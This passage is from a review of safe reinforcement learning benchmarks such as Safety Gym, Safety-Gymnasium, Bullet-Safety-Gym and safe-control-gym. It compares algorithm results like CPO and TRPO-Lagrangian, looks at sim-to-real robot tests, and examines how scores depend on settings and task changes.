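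The comparison is uneven because the "untrained" GP-MPC controller already had a model of the physics. The equations in this prior model had the right form, although Yuan and colleagues had deliberately overestimated the parameters by 150 per cent. GP-MPC only had to correct the errors, while PPO and SAC had to learn from scratch how the machine responds to a command. The count of 1,000 seconds also excludes any work spent deriving the equations. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the prior model. They also did not fully tune PPO and SAC, and noted that PPO learns more steadily with larger batches of data.

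The comparison therefore measures how much data a roughly correct model can save. This is more relevant to a drone, whose equations of motion are well known, than to a robot working among people, whose movements a few equations can't describe.

The prior model also helped with safety. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC needed far less data to reduce its violations than PPO with a safety layer, an added network that corrects commands likely to break a constraint. After training, both violated constraints for a similar fraction of the time. Plain PPO also improved but did not match GP-MPC. In a harder test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that ran outside its permitted area. GP-MPC balanced following the path against respecting the limits, while PPO with the safety layer struggled to do both.

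Controllers with a prior model also performed better when the pole's length changed, but they had no clear advantage when random noise disturbed the commands. PPO became more robust to different poles after training on poles of varying length. Another learner, trained against an opponent that disturbed its commands, withstood noise well but was less robust to a changed pole.

### Tests on physical robots

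Safe-control-gym has the most direct link to hardware of the five suites. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest in which teams developed controllers in an extended version of the suite. The organisers then ran them on a real Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. The drone had to pass through a series of gates without hitting anything, although its exact mass and the gates' exact positions were uncertain.

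The organisers had connected the simulator to the Crazyflie's own control software. To test it, they flew seven routes 30 times each, and the real and simulated paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average. The differences were larger in the finalists' more demanding flights, where even the closest match had a typical error of about 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction. One team's drone fell a few seconds behind the simulated one. Another team's controller relied on slow calculations. The simulator set no time limit on them, but in real flight the controller had to fall back on a more cautious method.

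These flights are stronger evidence for the simulator than for reinforcement learning. The winning team used conventional path planning, and some participants thought the task and scoring gave them little reason to use learning. A motion-capture system also gave the controllers the drone's position, which made the task easier than flying with onboard sensors alone.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, flew learned policies. They trained PPO with a filter that replaces dangerous commands. In safe-control-gym, the filter cut the share of training steps that broke a constraint from 83 per cent to 0.2 per cent. CPO, which tries to keep expected cost within its limit at every update, failed to learn the same task.

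The policies for the real Crazyflie were trained in a different simulation that included the drone's own software. All of them flew with the filter switched on. The best policy trained with the filter earned an average return of 316 out of a possible 375, compared with 264 for ordinary PPO. PPO with a penalty for violations reached 312, so training with the filter raised the return only slightly more than the penalty did. The published flight results do not include the number of violations.

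More recently, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) also used a physical cart-pole and a quadrotor in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*. They first tested each policy, a very small neural network, on many random simulated scenarios to put an upper limit on its probability of failure. They then moved the policies directly from simulation to the machines, and report that they stayed safe and performed well. The limit applies to the real machines only as far as the scenarios resemble real conditions.

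Safety Gym has a looser connection to hardware. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) developed a method on its Push task, altered the simulation to match a real set-up, and then used the method to make a real robot push a box around obstacles. The learned policy chooses only where the robot should go next, and a separate planner finds a path that avoids the obstacles, so much of the safety comes from the planner rather than from what the agent learned. The planner requires the obstacles' positions and treats the obstacles as stationary.

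There is no known robot test of a policy trained in the Real-World RL suite. In the closest work, As and colleagues used tasks from that suite and from Safety Gym to move policies between simulations with different physics. Their physical tests used different machines, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot.

On both machines, they tested a common technique called domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many simulations with different physical properties. The resulting policies met their cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. As and colleagues then added a penalty to the cost during training:

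new cost = *c* + *λv*

Here *v* measures how much the simulations' predictions of what will happen next differ, and *λ* sets the weight of that difference. The penalty steers the robot away from situations where the simulator is likely to be wrong. Policies trained this way stayed within the limit on both machines, in five trials with the car and ten with the Go1.

All of these studies trained the learned policies in simulation before using them to control a robot. They tested whether a finished policy was safe on hardware but did not measure safe exploration, which would require a robot to learn by trial and error on the hardware.

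Bullet-Safety-Gym also scores only the finished policy, and Gronauer's experiments were all in simulation. Domain randomisation failed on the car and the Go1, which shows that a policy can pass this kind of test and still be unsafe outside the simulator.

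## How widely is each benchmark used, and do their results agree?

Of the five suites, Safety Gym probably has the most widely used tasks, but researchers now mostly run them in a newer program called Safety-Gymnasium. Where researchers have tested the same algorithms on two suites, the results agree on which algorithm works best. They disagree on whether CPO succeeds in its aim of keeping expected cost within the limit at every update.

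### Citations, stars and code

The 2022 survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* called Safety Gym one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Citation counts are a poor way to check this because researchers often cite a benchmark without running it. For example, Tomilin and colleagues list Safety Gym, AI Safety Gridworlds, Bullet-Safety-Gym and safe-control-gym in a table of existing benchmarks, but test their algorithms on their own tasks.

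Researchers also cite these papers for reasons other than their benchmarks. Ray and colleagues cite AI Safety Gridworlds partly for its list of safety problems. Tomilin and colleagues cite the Safety Gym paper as the source of PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm they test.

GitHub stars, which users give to projects that interest them, can also be a misleading measure of use. Recent papers use Bullet-Safety-Gym's tasks far more often than those of Leike and colleagues, but in 2024 its repository had 62 stars, while theirs had 593, according to Ecosyste.ms.

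AI Safety Gridworlds and Bullet-Safety-Gym are no longer under development. DeepMind has archived the AI Safety Gridworlds repository, which last changed in May 2022. Gronauer last changed Bullet-Safety-Gym in July 2023, and its front page is now labeled "Archive" and points to Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym.

### Safety Gym's successor

Safety Gym relied on mujoco-py, which connects Python to the MuJoCo physics engine. Safety Gym was hard to install because mujoco-py's developers stopped updating it after 2021 and it needed specific compiler versions. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced mujoco-py with a direct connection to MuJoCo, and users can install it with a single command.

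Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's Point, Car and Doggo robots and its Goal, Button and Push tasks. It adds two robots (a model racing car and the four-legged Ant), more realistic scenes for agents with camera input, and tasks for several agents at once. Circle, which Safety Gym included only for debugging, became a full task. In the new Velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for running forwards and receives a cost signal of 1 on every step above a speed limit.

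Ji and colleagues also adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots in Safety-Gymnasium, because the originals wobbled too much as they moved. A PointGoal1 score from Safety-Gymnasium therefore comes from a slightly different robot than a 2019 Safety Gym score on the task of the same name.

*GUARD* (2023) is another customisable benchmark with its own algorithms. It reports return, cost and cost rate, as Safety Gym does, but divides them by TRPO's figures instead of PPO's, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly.

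### What recent papers run on

Eleven papers on safe reinforcement learning, dated May 2025 to November 2026, give a better idea of current use, although they are not a random sample. All eleven use tasks from Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium, and six also use tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym. None lists AI Safety Gridworlds, the Real-World RL suite or safe-control-gym among the test environments it describes. The last two still have users, though. As and colleagues used tasks from the Real-World RL suite in 2025, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies in safe-control-gym in 2024.

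Six of the eleven papers run the simulators directly:

- *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* both use Point and Car on the Goal and Circle tasks.
- *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses the same two robots for navigation.
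- *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) runs CarGoal from camera images.
- *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) uses a simplified CarGoal.
- *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PointGoal and CarGoal, and is the only one of the eleven to run a Bullet-Safety-Gym task, CarRun, directly.

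None of the six describes a test with Doggo, the robot that constrained algorithms handled worst in 2019.

Searching for the name "Safety Gym" does not reliably show which version a paper used. *Controlling Underestimation Bias* cites Ji and colleagues for what it calls Safety Gym, while *Extreme Value Policy Optimization* reports using Safety-Gymnasium and then describes Safety Gym as OpenAI's work.

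The other five papers use DSRL, a collection of recordings that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made for offline learning. An offline agent learns only from recorded episodes and does not act until training is over. To make the recordings, Liu and colleagues trained agents under a range of cost limits, pooled their episodes and removed many of the near-duplicates. That left about 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks:

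| Source | Tasks | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | Point and Car on Goal, Button, Push and Circle; five Velocity tasks |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | All four robots on Run and Circle |
| MetaDrive, a driving simulator | 9 | Three road types at three traffic densities |

DSRL reuses half of Bullet-Safety-Gym's 16 tasks, but none of the Gather or Reach tasks. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses all 38 DSRL tasks. Other papers that use DSRL include *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026).

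These five papers use Safety Gym's tasks but do not study safe exploration, because their agents learn offline from data that other agents recorded earlier. Any accidents happened while that data was being recorded. DSRL divides the trained policy's cost by the cost limit, and *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* counts a policy as safe if the result is below 1. This measure is much closer to Bullet-Safety-Gym's end-of-training test than to Safety Gym's cost rate.

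### Two sets of baseline results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks, with three training runs per task. PPO and TRPO ignore costs. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian penalize costs and carry the penalty over from one update to the next, while CPO calculates a new penalty at every update. The scores below are relative to PPO's.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate | Constraint violation |
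|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.004 | 1.132 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |

CPO's return was more than twice TRPO-Lagrangian's, but CPO achieved it by exceeding the cost limit. Its excess cost was 59 per cent of PPO's, while TRPO-Lagrangian's was about 2 per cent. Under Safety Gym's ranking rule, CPO's higher return therefore does not count in its favour.

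The averages also hide large differences between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57 per cent of PPO's return with Point, 37 per cent with Car and 5 per cent with Doggo. PPO could teach Doggo to walk, and constrained algorithms could steer Point around hazards, but none of these algorithms learned to make Doggo walk while avoiding hazards.

CPO's failure surprised Ray and colleagues because it contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced the algorithm, whose lead author, Joshua Achiam, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper. To predict how an update will change the expected cost, CPO uses an approximation that is accurate only for small updates. Ray and colleagues inferred that approximation errors caused the constraint violations, and that Safety Gym's tasks were harder than those in earlier tests of CPO.

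Gronauer tested CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on Bullet-Safety-Gym's 16 tasks, with four runs per task. TRPO-Lagrangian beat the other three constrained algorithms on 10 tasks. This time CPO's final policy met the cost limit on 13 tasks, as many as TRPO-Lagrangian's. On the other three, CPO exceeded the limit by 2, 5 and 21 per cent.

On Bullet-Safety-Gym, CPO lost the advantage in return that it had on Safety Gym. Averaged over the 16 tasks, it earned about 35 per cent of plain TRPO's return, compared with 48 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian. Results from both suites favour TRPO-Lagrangian under a cost limit, but for different reasons. CPO took too many risks on Safety Gym, whereas on Bullet-Safety-Gym it usually stayed within the limit but earned less return.

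### Why did CPO keep the limit on one suite and not the other?

Gronauer attributes CPO's high costs on Safety Gym to exploration noise that stayed constant. This noise is random variation that the program adds to actions during training, and it can push a robot into a nearby hazard even if the chosen action was safe. Gronauer reports that CPO could meet the cost limit once the noise declined.

The two experiments also differed in how their settings were chosen. Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warned that better settings might exist. Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings for CPO on every task and reported the one with the highest return among those that met the cost limit, so CPO had nine chances to meet the limit on each task.

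Ray and colleagues and Gronauer both measured constraint violation at the end of training, so the timing may explain little of the difference between their results. Ray and colleagues used training episodes, in which the policy still acted with noise, while Gronauer switched the noise off and ran a separate test.

The suites also differ in their robots, obstacles, episode lengths and physics engines. Nobody varied these factors one at a time, so the comparison cannot isolate any one cause.

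A later experiment narrows the possibilities a little. Ji and colleagues ran three versions of CPO (OpenAI's, Gronauer's and their own) on the same four navigation tasks. Costs in the table are multiples of the limit, so anything above 1 is a violation.

| Task | OpenAI's version | Gronauer's version | Ji and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.99 | 2.05 | 1.10 |
| PointButton1 | 3.01 | 3.25 | 1.61 |
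| CarGoal1 | 2.49 | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| CarButton1 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.75 |

All three versions of CPO broke the limit on every task, so a better implementation probably isn't the only reason CPO succeeded on Bullet-Safety-Gym. Gronauer's version of TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all four tasks. If Ji and colleagues didn't tune Gronauer's CPO separately for each task, tuning could still explain much of the difference.

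CPO did better at running under a speed limit. Ji and colleagues' version met the limit on all six such tasks, Gronauer's on five and OpenAI's on three. Navigation among randomly placed obstacles seems to be harder for CPO, but it met the limit on seven of the eight Gather and Reach tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym, which are of that kind. It achieved very little on some of them, though. On CarReach it earned 4 per cent of TRPO's return, and a car that reaches few goals has less need to go near obstacles.

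Ji and colleagues also tested their version of CPO on all 18 constrained tasks that Safety-Gymnasium inherited from Safety Gym. It exceeded the limit on 11 and stayed within it on seven. Five of those seven used the Doggo robot, and on three of those five CPO earned almost no reward. This supports Ray and colleagues' finding more than Gronauer's.

### How much depends on the settings?

Gronauer found no combination of settings that kept costs within the limit on every task, so he had to search a wide range of values for each task separately. Reinforcement learning is generally sensitive to its settings, but he found constrained algorithms more sensitive because they have extra components to tune. He recommends testing new algorithms over a grid of settings instead of relying on the defaults.

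Even a minor choice, such as the rule a Lagrangian method uses to adjust the weight of its penalty, can affect results. TRPO-Lagrangian's costs swung around the limit more when Gronauer used Adam, a popular rule, than when he used stochastic gradient descent, a simpler one. Adam worked better for PDO, another method with an adjustable penalty, but PDO's final cost was still between 3.6 and 5.7 times the limit on three of the four Run tasks.

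Ji and colleagues observed similar swings with PPO-Lagrangian. If the penalty weight starts high, the agent explores more safely but may fail to learn the task. Costs oscillate if the weight adapts too quickly, and learning suffers if it adapts too slowly. The agent spent less time far above the cost limit when the rule for updating the weight also responded to past errors and to how fast costs were changing.

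The small number of training runs is another weakness. Tomilin and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their results fell quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they used ten for most experiments. Ray and colleagues used three and Gronauer used four, so small differences on a single task in either study may be due to chance.

Tuning did not prevent violations during training in any of Gronauer's searches. PPO-Lagrangian had the lowest cost rate on Safety Gym, but still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO.

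### Have newer algorithms beaten the 2019 scores?

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium's 2023 benchmark share nine level 1 tasks, so their results can be roughly compared. In 2019 TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 51 per cent of PPO's return on these tasks. In Ji and colleagues' 2023 results, it averaged 52 per cent and exceeded the limit on four of the nine tasks, by at most 29 per cent. The robots and the version of PPO used for comparison had both changed, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence, but the results show no sign of a large improvement from better code.

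Newer algorithms did not solve the harder tasks either. Ji and colleagues published results for eight constrained algorithms, several of them developed after CPO. On the three level 1 Button tasks, no algorithm that met the limit earned more than 2 per cent of PPO's return. Goal was easier, and on PointGoal1 TRPO-Lagrangian kept within the limit and earned 72 per cent of PPO's return.

Dividing an algorithm's return by PPO's makes scores comparable across tasks only if PPO can do those tasks, so some scores look better than they are. On PointPush1, an algorithm called RCPO met the limit and earned 5.3 times PPO's return, mainly because PPO had barely learned to push the box.

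Later results are hard to place on the 2019 scale because many papers alter the tasks. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* speeds up learning by making each simulation step cover 2.5 times as much time, following two earlier papers. At the same speed, a robot that took 20 steps to cross a hazard would then take 8, so its cost would fall from 20 to 8 even though it behaved no more safely. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* uses one fixed layout of CarGoal and reduces the task to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* uses a version with camera images, which is harder than the original.

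Training length also matters. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming's CPO kept within the cost limit after a million steps but had a return of only 2.9. Ji and colleagues' CPO had a return of 20.5 and a cost of 27.4, just over the limit. CPO would therefore count as safe on this task in the first study and unsafe in the second, although the second agent was far better at reaching goals.

For these reasons, no single number can show how far the field has surpassed the 2019 scores. The broadest recent comparison comes from Tomilin and colleagues, who trained seven constrained algorithms for 500 million steps each, 50 times as long as Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots. Tomilin's team used their own tasks, some derived from Safety-Gymnasium's, and did not include CPO. No algorithm performed best on every task, and learning a safe policy from camera images remained largely unsolved.
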